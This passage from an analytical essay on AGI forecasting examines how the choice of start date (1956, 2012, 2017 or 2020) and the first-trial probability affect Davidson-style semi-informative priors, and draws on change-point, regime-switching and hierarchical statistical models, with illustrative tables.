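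Counting more trials per year raises the chance of future success, but it also adds past failures. In his central case, Davidson counts the period from 2020 to 2036 as 40 typical years of attempts instead of 16. If he still counted only 64 past failures, the forecast would be about 10%. The extra failures lower it to 8%.

The penalty is larger for someone who thought AGI was relatively easy. Davidson's high-end case has a first-trial probability of 1/100 and research growing by 16% a year, so that each year counts as about 3.5 typical years. The record to 2020 then holds 226 failures, and the next 16 years hold 56 attempts:

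56/(100 + 226 + 56) = 15%

The choice of start date matters more when counting effort than when counting calendar years. Starting in 2000 leaves only 71 failures in the denominator and raises the researcher-year forecast to 25%, while the same change adds only about three percentage points to the calendar-year forecast. In the central case, starting in 2000 raises the researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10% and the calendar-year forecast by less than one point.

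Faster growth can also raise the forecast only up to a limit. As the number of trials per year increases, the first-trial probability matters less, until the forecast depends only on the ratio of future trials to past ones. With steady growth, that ratio is the same as for calendar years. The chance of AGI by 2036 can therefore approach but not exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%. Starting in 2000 raises the limit to 16/36, or 44%.

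Only growth that speeds up can raise the ceiling without a new start date. Compute does this in Davidson's high-spending case, where it grows faster after 2020 than it did on average before, but the ceiling is still only 26%. Faster growth in the number of researchers takes longer to have an effect. If that growth jumps from 11% to 16% a year, total researcher-years keep growing at 11% at first and approach 16% only gradually, because each year's work is small compared with the accumulated total.

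Someone who thinks the failures before 2012 are irrelevant should still restart the count, even if they count effort instead of years. Counting effort corrects for how hard people tried, but having more people take part in a year of futile work doesn't make that year more informative.

### Does effort drive progress steadily?

Counting compute makes sense only if a given percentage increase in compute brings similar progress at different times. Davidson's forecasts are sensitive to how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research. In the high-spending case with his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 22% if one doubling of compute is enough and 8.1% if it takes ten.

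Newer data leave the rate uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of language-model training become three times as efficient each year. If researcher-years double every 6.6 years, efficiency doubles more than ten times for each doubling of research. The paper also cites two- to threefold annual growth in the total staff of the leading AI companies. If those companies represent the whole field, efficiency doubles only 1 to 1.6 times for each doubling of research. The results from these two ways of counting researchers span almost the entire range that Davidson considered.

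The exchange rate may not be constant either. The paper cites a finding that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest ones. Some of the apparent progress by researchers may therefore depend on the scale of the models.

Recent progress has also depended less on the main training stage. 80,000 Hours reports that growth in that stage slowed somewhat after companies found more effective ways to use compute, such as training models to reason by rewarding correct answers and letting them think for longer. A count based on the largest training run misses the compute used for experiments and for running finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines researchers, experiments and the running of models, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. This measures effort better, but it needs detailed company data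 and is hard to extend back to 1956.

Counting researchers may become harder too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that, at current rates of growth in compute and efficiency, the number of artificial researchers that can be run at the same cost would grow 18-fold in a little over a year. Counting each as a full researcher would greatly increase the number of trials. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that growth slows when humans remain essential for some tasks, because those tasks become the bottleneck. Some such tasks are likely to remain before AGI exists, given how AGI is defined.

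Counting effort instead of years can also make the forecast date for AGI later. Besiroglu estimates that AI has gained one major capability for roughly every three orders of magnitude of compute, or about one every three years. He thinks AGI may need several more, perhaps including the ability to act independently and to stay coherent over long periods. But he thinks compute can grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it takes up a sizable fraction of world output. If AGI needs three more capabilities, extrapolating by years puts it nine years away, but extrapolating by compute requires nine more orders of magnitude, over twice his estimate of what is available.

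Davidson's framework has the same feature. 80,000 Hours expects that investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, after which each year would contain fewer trials. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year for the first 150 years of effort and then stays constant. This calculation gives a 67% chance that AGI takes longer than 150 years and a 41% chance that it takes longer than 1.2 million years.

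## The case for weighing several regimes at once

A forecaster who is unsure when to start counting can weight several start dates. Davidson does this in his final forecast. His central case puts 85% on 1956 and 15% on a late start, and his high-end case puts 20% on 1956 and 80% on late starts. His summary gives the late date as 2000, but according to the notes to the full calculation, the central case's whole 15% goes to a rule that counts compute and begins at the brain-based threshold, which training runs crossed around 2015. The high-end case gives 20% to that rule and most of the remaining late weight to rules that start in 2000.

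The central case gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and the high-end case gives 18%. The start dates alone explain little of that gap. When Davidson moves the start date for the calendar-year and researcher-year rules in his central case from 1956 to 2000, the forecast rises only from 7.3% to 7.4%. The high-end case also uses a higher first-trial probability and faster growth in research and compute.

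### Updating the weights

The set of weights, which Davidson calls a hyperprior, should change as the years pass without AGI. The forecaster multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave in advance to AGI not arriving in those years, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

He uses a button to show why this step is necessary. A forecaster gives equal weight to two theories, one that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and the other that the button can't make a sound at all. If the weights never change, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the probability of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But the second theory guarantees three silent presses and has a weight of 50%, so the probability must be at least 50%. The forecaster can remove this contradiction by raising the weight on the second theory after each silent press.

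For AGI, the update mostly removes weight from optimistic rules with an early start. For example, three rules that count calendar years from 1956 could start with equal weight and have first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If the weights stay equal, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%. Updating on the failures through 2020 reduces the weight on the 1/10 rule from a third to 7%, and the forecast falls to 5.4%.

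Rules that start late lose much less weight. Davidson splits the weight evenly between his standard calendar-year rule and a rule in which the number of researchers grows by 21% a year. By 2020, the second rule's weight drops from 50% to 38% if it starts in 1956, but only to 48% if it starts in 2000. The compute rule that begins at the brain-based threshold gains weight in the same test and ends at 55%.

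The start date also affects how much weight the forecaster should give to AGI being impossible. Suppose that weight begins at 20%, and the other 80% goes to a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/10. Counting from 1956, the weight on impossibility rises to 67% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight rises only to 29% and the chance is 6.3%, so the higher first-trial probability gives a slightly lower forecast. Counting from 2012, the weight rises only to 32% even at 1/10, because eight failures are much less surprising under that rule than 64.

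Davidson sets the initial weights by intuition but requires that they not already reflect the failure to build AGI. Someone who favors a late start date because so many years have passed without AGI since the early one, and then updates the weights on that failure, counts the same evidence twice.

### An update to 2026

The calculation for 1956 and 2012 is short. With a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the chance that n trials all fail is

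(N − 1)/(N + n − 1)

If AGI does not arrive before the end of 2026, the count from 1956 will contain 70 failures and the count from 2012 will contain 14. With N at 100, the probability of those failures is 99/169, or 0.586, under the 1956 rule and 99/113, or 0.876, under the 2012 rule. The second probability is 1.5 times the first, so a forecaster who started with 15% on the 2012 rule would multiply odds of 15 to 85 by 1.5 and end with 21%.

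| First-trial probability | Factor in favor of 2012 | Weight on 2012, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 4.7 | 46% |

At 1/100, moving six percentage points of weight from the 1956 rule to the 2012 rule barely affects the forecast. For the ten years after 2026, the 1956 rule gives a 5.6% chance of AGI and the 2012 rule gives 8.1%, so the weighted average rises from 6.0% to 6.1%.

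The late rule affects the average forecast more if its first-trial probability is also higher. At 1/20, it gives a 23% chance of AGI in those ten years. It gave the record a probability of 0.576, slightly lower than the 1956 rule did, so its weight stays at about 15%. The average forecast is then 8.2%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the forecaster's initial judgment that deep learning made AGI easier, and fourteen failures are too few to test that judgment well.

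### The years before the late start

The comparison is flawed because it scores the 1956 rule on 70 years and the 2012 rule on only 14. The 2012 rule makes no prediction about the years from 1957 to 2012, but the calculation treats it as having predicted them correctly and with certainty.

That would be fair to someone who holds that AGI was impossible before 2012, because their theory did imply 56 failures and deserves credit for them. But a forecaster can use a late start without believing this. They can hold that the symbol-manipulating programs of the 1960s had a real chance of leading to AGI but failed, and that deep learning is different enough to need a fresh estimate. On this view the early years had a hazard of their own, and the theory has to explain why AGI did not arrive in them.

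If the old regime also had a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of its 56 failures was 99/155, or 0.639, and the chance of the whole record was 0.639 × 0.876, or 0.560. This is slightly less than the 0.586 from the single long count, so the weight on a 2012 restart falls from 15% to 14%, whereas the flawed comparison raised it to 21%. Under Laplace's rule, a factor of 4.7 in favor of the restart becomes a factor of 12 against it, because the forecaster now has to explain failure in two periods that each began with even odds of immediate success. The weight on 2012 then falls to 1.4%.

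The flawed comparison also can't identify a start date, because it always favors the latest one, whatever happened in AI research. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability of the record is 0.876 if the count starts at the end of 2012, 0.943 if it starts at the end of 2020, and 1 if it starts at the end of 2026, since that count contains no failures.

Somebody in 1956 who gave a 15% chance to a later restart, spread evenly over the next 70 years, would have put only 0.2% on 2012. A forecaster who now puts 15% on 2012 must therefore be using evidence from that year and after. This is fine, but the evidence then belongs in the model, where it can count against a restart as well as for one. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about the pace of progress and the distance to AGI, while conceding that some people will consider it the most important evidence available.

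### Using progress to date the regime

A model that repairs the flaw needs two pieces of data for each year: a measure of AI progress, and whether AGI arrived. Each year belongs to a regime, which the forecaster cannot observe directly. Every regime has its own average rate of progress, μ, and its own annual hazard, h. If year t belongs to regime z and shows progress y, the whole record without AGI has the probability

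∏ f(y | μ_z) × (1 − h_z)

where the product runs over all the years and f is the probability of seeing that much progress in that regime. (For a continuous measure, f is a probability density.) Every theory now has to account for every year. A theory with a break in 2012 gains support only if progress before and after 2012 really looks different, and it has to state a hazard for the years before the break.

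Progress figures provide most of the evidence about when the break occurred. Suppose the hazard of AGI was 0.5% a year before the break and 2% after it. Fourteen years without AGI have a probability of 93% at the old hazard and 75% at the new one, so they favor "no break" by a factor of only 1.2. A few years of unusually fast progress can favor a break by a factor of hundreds.

Econometricians developed the progress half of such a model for interest rates, inflation and other economic series. In the change-point model that Siddhartha Chib published in 1998, the forecaster assumes a certain number of breaks between regimes. In each period the series either stays in its regime or moves to the next one, and it can't go back. The chance of staying has a beta distribution, the same family that Davidson uses for the hazard of AGI. The forecaster then calculates a probability for every possible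 set of break dates, based on how well the regimes fit the data between them. The forecaster repeats this for different numbers of breaks, starting from zero, and compares the results.

Ryan Adams and David MacKay's online change-point method, from 2007, does a similar calculation as each new figure arrives. It keeps a list of possible start dates for the current regime, each with a weight. When a new figure comes in, the method:

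- predicts the figure separately for each start date, using only the data since that date
- multiplies each weight by the probability that the prediction gave to the actual figure
- moves a small share of every weight to a new start date, in case a regime has just begun
- rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

This is a hyperprior over start dates, updated on progress where Davidson's is updated on non-arrival.

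A hypothetical example shows how quickly the weights can move. Suppose AI progress has averaged 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for decades, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between years. The forecaster assigns a 2% chance each year to a single permanent jump in the average to 0.8. Progress is then exactly 0.8 every year. If yearly progress is normally distributed around the average, each such year is about four times as likely if the jump has happened as if it hasn't (exp(0.5²/(2 × 0.3²)) ≈ 4).

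| Years at the faster rate | Probability that a jump has occurred |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 97% |

After five years the forecaster is nearly sure of a jump but less sure of its date, with 73% on the correct year and 18% on the one after. This would take longer with real data, because the forecaster would have to estimate the new rate instead of knowing it in advance, and the figures would be noisier. Still, the example shows how a forecaster can infer a recent start date from the data instead of choosing one, and how the same method would lead them to abandon that date if the next few figures fell back to 0.3.

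### Regimes that return or end

An old regime can never return in the change-point model, but it can in the economist James Hamilton's Markov-switching model from the late 1980s. Hamilton's model has a small number of states, such as recession and expansion, and a fixed chance of moving from each state to each of the others. When a state returns, it has the same parameters as before.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) explain in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* that if states recur, the switching model has fewer parameters to estimate and can use the data more efficiently. If states don't recur, they note, its estimates will not settle on the right values however much data the forecaster collects.

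Which past failures count as evidence about deep learning's chances depends on whether AI has been in this state before. If deep learning is another "boom", the failures of earlier booms count, and a forecaster excludes only those from AI winters, the periods of reduced funding and interest after a boom. If it is a new state, the forecaster excludes the failures from both booms and winters. Progress figures can help settle this only if somebody measured progress in the earlier booms on the same scale.

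Switching also changes the forecast for the years ahead. Suppose the hazard of AGI is 2% a year in a boom and 0.2% a year in a winter, with a 10% chance each year of moving from either state to the other. A forecaster who assumes that the current boom will last gives an 18% chance of AGI in ten years. Allowing for switches lowers this to 13%. A forecaster who restarts the count in 2012 and assumes that deep learning will continue unchanged leaves out the possibility of a switch, even if the new regime is real.

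Pesaran and colleagues make the same criticism of Chib's model as a forecasting tool. The model treats the last regime in the data as permanent, although a series that has broken several times will probably break again. To forecast beyond the next break, a forecaster needs some idea of what an unseen regime might look like.

They use a hierarchical model, which treats the parameters of each regime as draws from a common distribution and estimates the center and spread of that distribution from the regimes seen so far. The next regime will probably resemble past ones if those were all alike, but the forecast for it has to be wide if they differed widely. The model also uses the length of past regimes to estimate how likely a new break is. The final forecast averages over different numbers of past breaks and over futures with no new break, one new break or several.

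A forecaster who uses one long count in effect assumes that the spread between regimes is zero, while one who restarts the count completely assumes a spread so large that old regimes carry no information. The hierarchical model includes both as special cases and estimates the spread from the data.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the approach on the monthly interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They fitted the model to data from 1947 to 1997, found six breaks, and forecast each of the next 60 months. They also made forecasts from simpler methods that resemble the positions on AGI:

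| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Whole record, no breaks | 2.06 |
| Last five years only | 2.00 |
| Whole record, with older data discounted | 2.04 |
| Hierarchical model, allowing for new breaks | 1.36 |

Using only the last five years of data was hardly better than treating the whole record as one regime. The hierarchical model did better than both, but the test covered one series, and all the forecasts started from the same month. Interest rates fell sharply from 2001, probably because of another break, which favors a model that expects breaks. The model also had seven regimes to learn from. Even so, when the researchers started with too narrow an assumption about how much regimes differ, the estimates for different regimes bunched around the common average.

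### How five years can outweigh fifty

The spread between regimes determines how much a forecaster should trust a few recent years. The simplest version of the hierarchical model gives an exact formula for this.

Let μ₀ be the average rate of progress across regimes. The rates of individual regimes vary around it with a standard deviation of τ, and single years vary around their regime's rate with a standard deviation of σ. A new regime has lasted n years, and progress in those years averaged ȳ. The forecaster estimates the new regime's rate by giving a weight w to the recent years and the rest to the long-run average:

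w ȳ + (1 − w) μ₀

If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of this estimate is

w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² τ²

The first term comes from the noise in a short record. The second comes from assuming that the new regime resembles the old ones. A larger w increases the first and reduces the second. The total is smallest when w σ²/n equals (1 − w) τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

With σ at 0.3 and n at 5, σ²/n is 0.018. If τ is 0.2, τ² is 0.04 and the weight on the recent years is 0.04/0.058, or 69%. If τ is 0.05, τ² is 0.0025 and the weight is 12%.

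| Years in the new regime | Weight on them if τ = 0.2 | Weight on them if τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3% |
| 5 | 69% | 12% |
| 14 | 86% | 28% |

The recent years get half the weight when n equals σ²/τ². That takes a little over two years if τ is 0.2, and 36 years if τ is 0.05. Suppose progress averaged 0.2 orders of magnitude a year in the past and 0.6 in the last five years. If τ is 0.2, the best estimate of the current rate is 0.48. If τ is 0.05, the estimate is 0.25, and the forecaster should regard most of the recent speed as luck.

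The number of old years doesn't appear in the formula. Fifty years of data can give a very precise estimate of the old rate, but only a comparison between regimes can show how far a new regime is likely to depart from it. Five years of data from the new regime can therefore outweigh fifty from the old one. This also makes the argument hard to apply to AI, where a forecaster has very few regimes from which to estimate τ.

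The formula assumes that the forecaster knows μ₀. If there is only one earlier regime, lasting fifty years, the forecaster has to estimate μ₀ from that regime's average. But the regime is a single draw from the common distribution and may have been unusual. The gap between the old average and the new regime's true rate then has a variance of 2τ² + σ²/50, where the second term is the noise in the old average. The weight on the five recent years rises from 69% to 82% with the larger τ, and from 12% to 27% with the smaller one. If τ is zero, the weight is 9%, because the recent years make up five of the 55 years of data.

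Even a forecaster who is certain that a break occurred should often keep some of the old data. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that including data from before a break can give the best forecasts, because those data make the estimate less noisy even though they bias it. Proof that deep learning changed the pace of AI progress would therefore justify discarding all the earlier data only if the change was also large compared with the noise in the few years that followed.

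### From faster progress to a higher chance of AGI

The weight formula applies to progress, which can be measured every year. The hazard of AGI is harder to estimate because no regime has produced AGI. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of no AGI in fourteen years is 87%, and at 3% it is 65%, so the record since 2012 favors the lower hazard by a factor of only 1.3. None of the models above can estimate the new hazard from so little evidence. They can show that progress became faster, but the forecaster has to supply the argument that faster progress raises the chance of AGI.

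One way to write that step is

new hazard = old hazard × (new rate of progress / old rate of progress)^β

The exponent β sets how strongly the hazard responds to the pace of measured progress. At β = 0, the pace has no effect, which might suit someone who thinks current methods are improving at the wrong things. At β = 1, progress that is twice as fast makes AGI twice as likely each year. A higher value would suit someone who also takes fast progress as a sign that researchers have found the right method.

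Suppose the old hazard was 0.5% a year, and progress averaged 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before the break and 0.6 in the five years since. Using the estimates of the current rate from the previous example, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is:

| Link from progress to hazard | If τ = 0.05 | If τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| β = 1 | 6.0% | 11% |
| β = 2 | 7.5% | 25% |

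The statistical model determines the column, and the forecaster's assumption determines the row. The assumption hardly matters when the regimes are similar, but its effect grows as they diverge, until it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

Davidson assumes something close to β = 1 when he adjusts the count from 5000 BC. He counts an ancient year for less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly for most of that time. One version weights each year by the growth in French income per person, as a rough measure of technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.0%, compared with 0.22% if every ancient year counts in full and 8.9% if none counts at all. Weighting by world population gives 4.6%, and weighting by world economic growth gives 4.0%. These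 weights keep the slow years in the count, but they assume that the chance of AGI rises in proportion to general technological progress.

A different kind of link depends on how far AI has come as well as how fast it is moving. Davidson describes one for people who are fairly confident of an upper limit. It spreads 80% of the probability of AGI evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ FLOP, his brain-based threshold, and 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, and leaves 20% for larger amounts. Each order of magnitude starts with a 4% chance. By 2020 training runs had already passed 2.7 of them without producing AGI, which raised the chance for the next one to 4.5%. This model gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if compute grows slowly and 29% if it grows quickly.

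Under this link, each order of magnitude of training compute that passes without AGI raises the chance that the next one will produce it, because fewer remain. If training compute has grown fourfold a year since 2020, the annual hazard was about 2.7% then and will be about 3.3% at the end of 2026. In Davidson's main model, the same growth without AGI lowers the chance that the next increase in compute will succeed. The models disagree because this one has an upper limit and Davidson's does not, so a better estimate of when deep learning began would not settle the disagreement.

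Technologies that did arrive could provide some evidence about the link. Davidson suggests listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them. To estimate β, a researcher would also need a yearly measure of progress toward each invention, made before anyone knew whether it would succeed. The list would have to include inventions that never arrived.

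## Choosing between 2012, 2017 and 2020

Forecasters can use a statistical model to look for a break in progress figures, but most people who restart the count pick a landmark instead: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 or GPT-3 in 2020. Each landmark goes with a different view of where AGI will come from. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks which ancestor the first AGI will share with today's language models. A forecaster who starts in 2012 is betting that AGI will descend from deep learning of some kind. One who starts in 2017 is betting on the transformer, and one who starts in 2020 on large, general language models. Each later bet is narrower, so it is less likely to be right.

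### 2012: deep networks win at image recognition

AlexNet was an eight-layer network trained on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. It learned visual features from the images, whereas its main rivals in the ImageNet contest used features that researchers had designed by hand.

Anyone who starts in 2012 must believe that deep networks can eventually reach AGI, and that earlier methods had so little chance of doing so that their failures are almost no evidence about deep learning. They don't need an opinion about transformers or language models.

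The best objection to 2012 is that the deep learning era had already begun. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) compiles data on 123 milestone systems and gives earlier examples of everything that made AlexNet notable. Researchers had pointed out the value of GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and were training image networks on them by 2006. By 2010 they had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, and such networks were already beating older methods at reading handwritten digits. The four leading speech recognition laboratories had come to favor deep learning before AlexNet won its contest. Sevilla and colleagues therefore prefer 2010, though they call the question open to reasonable debate.

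Moving the start back two years hardly affects a forecast. The gradual build-up is a bigger problem, because a restart needs a point at which hopeless attempts gave way to promising ones. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to convince anybody. If computing power was what was missing, it grew gradually, and attempts in 2008 were nearly as relevant as attempts in 2013.

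### 2017: one architecture for most tasks

Before 2017, researchers generally used one kind of network for images and another for text. The transformer began as a translation system, but over the next few years researchers adapted it to images, speech and much else. Anyone who starts the count in 2017 must believe that this common design brought AGI within reach, which has some appeal because AGI has to handle virtually every cognitive task. They must also believe that AGI will be developed from the transformer. If Yann LeCun is right that the field began pursuing the wrong approach around then, the years since have mostly not brought AGI closer.

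The transformer was invented in 2017, but the change that matters came later, when researchers adopted it widely. Patel suggested to Sutskever, who agreed, that the transformer did not become famous immediately and that researchers took it up as it proved effective with more and more computing power. Sutskever recalled that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 GPUs, the equivalent of perhaps two today. The largest training run of 2017 was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that did not use a transformer. Hardly anybody was trying to build AGI out of transformers in 2018, so that year should not count as a full failed attempt.

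### 2020: scale becomes the main route

In early 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They found that a model's error in predicting text follows a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computing power, provided that the model and its training data grow too. GPT-3 then showed how much a model could gain from scale. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he says the dates are approximate. He says companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might produce nothing.

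A forecaster who picks 2020 as the starting year must believe that developers can reach AGI by training general language models at ever larger scale, perhaps with additions. They must also regard the previous eight years of deep learning research as too scattered to count as an attempt to build AGI.

In 2020, developers learned a new way to use computing resources they already had. Sevilla and colleagues cite a comparison by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. The new knowledge can still justify restarting the forecast in 2020, because the earlier years without AGI were not failures of an approach that nobody was following.

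The more serious objection is that the regime may already be over. Sutskever thinks AI has returned to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He points out that the supply of training text is finite, says that models generalize far worse than people do, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He has an interest in this view, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying a different approach. But if he is right, a count from 2020 covers a regime that lasted about five years, and the forecaster needs a new estimate for what comes next.

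### What the start date does to a forecast

The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. They assume AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and give the chance that it arrives in the following ten years, using yearly trials and one virtual success. Each count begins at the end of the year shown, so the four landmark years have 70, 14, 9 and 6 failures. The last column discards every failure to date.

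| First-trial probability | From 1956 | From 2012 | From 2017 | From 2020 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 40% | 50% | 59% | 91% |
| 1/20 | 10% | 23% | 26% | 29% | 34% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

(If the start year itself also counts as a failure, Laplace's rule gives 38%, 48% and 56% for the three recent landmarks. No other figure changes by as much as one percentage point.)

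Restarting the count of failed years does little by itself to change a skeptic's forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, discarding all seventy years of failure raises the forecast from 5.6% to 9.2%. At 1/300, the choice of start date changes it by at most 0.6 percentage points. Davidson's comparison of 1956 and 2000 as start dates shows the same pattern.

Raising the first-trial probability changes the forecast much more than moving the start year. With a 2012 start, raising it from 1/100 to 1/20 takes the forecast from 8.1% to 23%, while moving the start from 2012 to 2020 at 1/20 adds only about five more points. Epoch AI's guide notes that Davidson's framework depends very heavily on this input, but misreports his best guess for it as 4%, which is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. His best guess is 1/300. With a 2012 start, the mistaken value gives a forecast of 21%, and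 the correct one gives 3.1%.

A forecaster who counts from 2012 cannot reach even odds of AGI by the end of 2036, because fourteen failures limit the forecast to about 42% however high the first-trial probability is. A forecaster who counts from 2020 can reach even odds with a first-trial probability of 1/5, but in 2020 that value would have given even odds of AGI by the end of 2024. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within ten years is probably relying on evidence about AI progress, and little on the start date.

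Later starts look more favorable to AGI in the table, which assumes that each regime can produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives deep learning of any kind an 80% chance of being able to reach AGI, transformers 60%, and scaled-up language models 40%. A regime that can reach AGI has a first-trial probability of 1/20, and one that can't has a hazard of zero. Each year without AGI then lowers the probability that the regime can reach it.

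| Start | Initial chance that the route can work | Chance after failures to 2026 | AGI by this route in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80% | 70% | 16% |
| 2017 | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| 2020 | 40% | 34% | 10% |

The order is now reversed. A later start raises the forecast by removing a few failures from the count, but here it lowers the forecast more by relying on a narrower hypothesis. Other routes to AGI would add to each total.

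### Arguments for a higher first-trial probability

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N means even odds of success within the first N − 1 years. So 1/20 means even odds within 19 years of the start, and 1/300 means even odds within 299. More generally, someone who gives a chance q of success within the first m years should set

N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q

One argument for a higher value comes from the restart itself. Davidson's 1/300 rests on a 25% chance of AGI within a century of 1956. If that figure is right but nobody could have succeeded before the end of 2012, the whole 25% falls in the 44 years that remain, and N is 1 + 44 × 3, or 133. The ten-year forecast becomes 6.4%, about twice what a restart gives at 1/300. The same calculation gives 7.4% for a 2017 start and 8.1% for 2020.

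Davidson's conjunctive model fixes the total for the first century in the same way. The weak point is the fixed 25%, which a forecaster could reasonably reduce after learning that more than half of the century was wasted. Keeping 1/300 after a restart in 2012 amounts to reducing it to 13%. A figure between 3% and 6% is therefore defensible even if the only thing special about deep learning is that earlier methods were hopeless.

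Another argument is based on how long past technologies took to deliver. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the first jumbo jet flew in 1969. The first general-purpose digital computers date from about 1945, and by 2015 three billion people were using the internet. If these examples justify even odds of success within 70 years, the first-trial probability is 1/71, and counting from 2012 gives 11%. But the examples are all successes, so they make technology look faster than it is. Their endpoints are also arbitrary, since nobody in 1903 was aiming at a jumbo jet. Within AI, the transformer led to ChatGPT in five years, but a popular chatbot is a much smaller goal than AGI.

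A third option is to compare AI since 2012 with other well-funded engineering efforts. For an ambitious goal that a serious scientific field is pursuing, Davidson's optimistic estimate is a 50% chance of success within 50 years, or about 1/50 in the first year. He thinks anything higher would be hard to justify. Starting from 2012, this estimate gives a forecast of 14%. The Apollo program might suggest a higher estimate, but rockets had already carried people into space when President Kennedy set its goal in 1961. It put people on the moon eight years later, and even odds within eight years corresponds to 1/9 in the first year and a forecast of 31%. Fusion research, by contrast, has had government funding since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity commercially.

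The choice of reference class depends on whether AI in 2012 was more like spaceflight in 1961 or fusion in 1955. In 1961 engineers knew the principle worked and could list most of what remained to be done. Nobody could do that for AGI in 2012, which favors Davidson's estimate over Apollo's. A forecaster who believes this had changed by 2020 can argue for a higher value from that date, but the argument has to be about the technology. Growth in funding is not enough, and a forecaster who measures effort instead of years has already counted it.

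Davidson's strongest reason for staying below 1/20 is that, when the count starts in 1956, higher values make the failure to build AGI look like strong evidence that AGI is impossible. This effect is much weaker when the count starts in 2012, so most of this argument no longer applies, although the reference classes still count against a high value.

The other objection comes from a commenter in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a discussion thread about Davidson's work. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is highly ambitious. The commenter argued that people know it is ambitious because 65 years of work have not produced it, so the same failures may count twice. This objection is weak against a 1956 start, since people already knew then that ambitious projects rarely succeed quickly. It is stronger against someone who restarts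 in 2012 and keeps a first-trial probability of 1/300, because much of what people knew by then about the difficulty of AGI came from the failures that the restart was supposed to discard. A forecaster who treats those failures as irrelevant can't also use them to justify a low first-trial probability.

A reader of Epoch AI's guide objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection is fair for 2012, when the AlexNet team was trying to classify photographs rather than build AGI. Converting the probability to even odds within N − 1 years avoids the problem, because a forecaster can judge a period of decades without saying what happened in its first year.

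### Rules for choosing a date

A forecaster who considers several start dates and keeps the most convenient one owes some penalty for having looked at the data first. A general rule, chosen for reasons that do not depend on the result, would be better. Four candidates are available:

| Start the count when... | Years it picks | Could people have applied it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| the main method changes | 2009–2012 for speech, 2012 for images, 2017 or later for text | Yes, within one subfield |
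| the inputs change | 2000, 2010 or 2015 | Only some years afterwards |
| researchers adopt AGI as their aim | 1956, or 2010–2015 for companies | Yes |
| one system handles many tasks | 2020, though 2017 and 2022 also have a case | Mostly |

The rule about methods best fits the reasoning behind a restart, which is that the old methods could not have worked. Speech researchers could even have applied it before AlexNet. But methods change often. Alexander's list of landmarks since 2010 includes modern deep learning, the transformer, the training of chatbots on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. The rule doesn't help a forecaster decide which of these changes is large enough to make earlier failures irrelevant.

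Inputs are easier to measure, but they suggest other years. Sevilla and colleagues place one change in training compute around 2010 and another in late 2015, when AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began a series of unusually large training runs. Their trend line for those runs starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, four times Davidson's brain-based threshold, which fits the estimate that training runs crossed that threshold around 2015. People could not have seen either change immediately, because it takes several data points to establish a new growth rate. For the 2015 group, Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a numerical cutoff to match. They say other readings of the data are possible.

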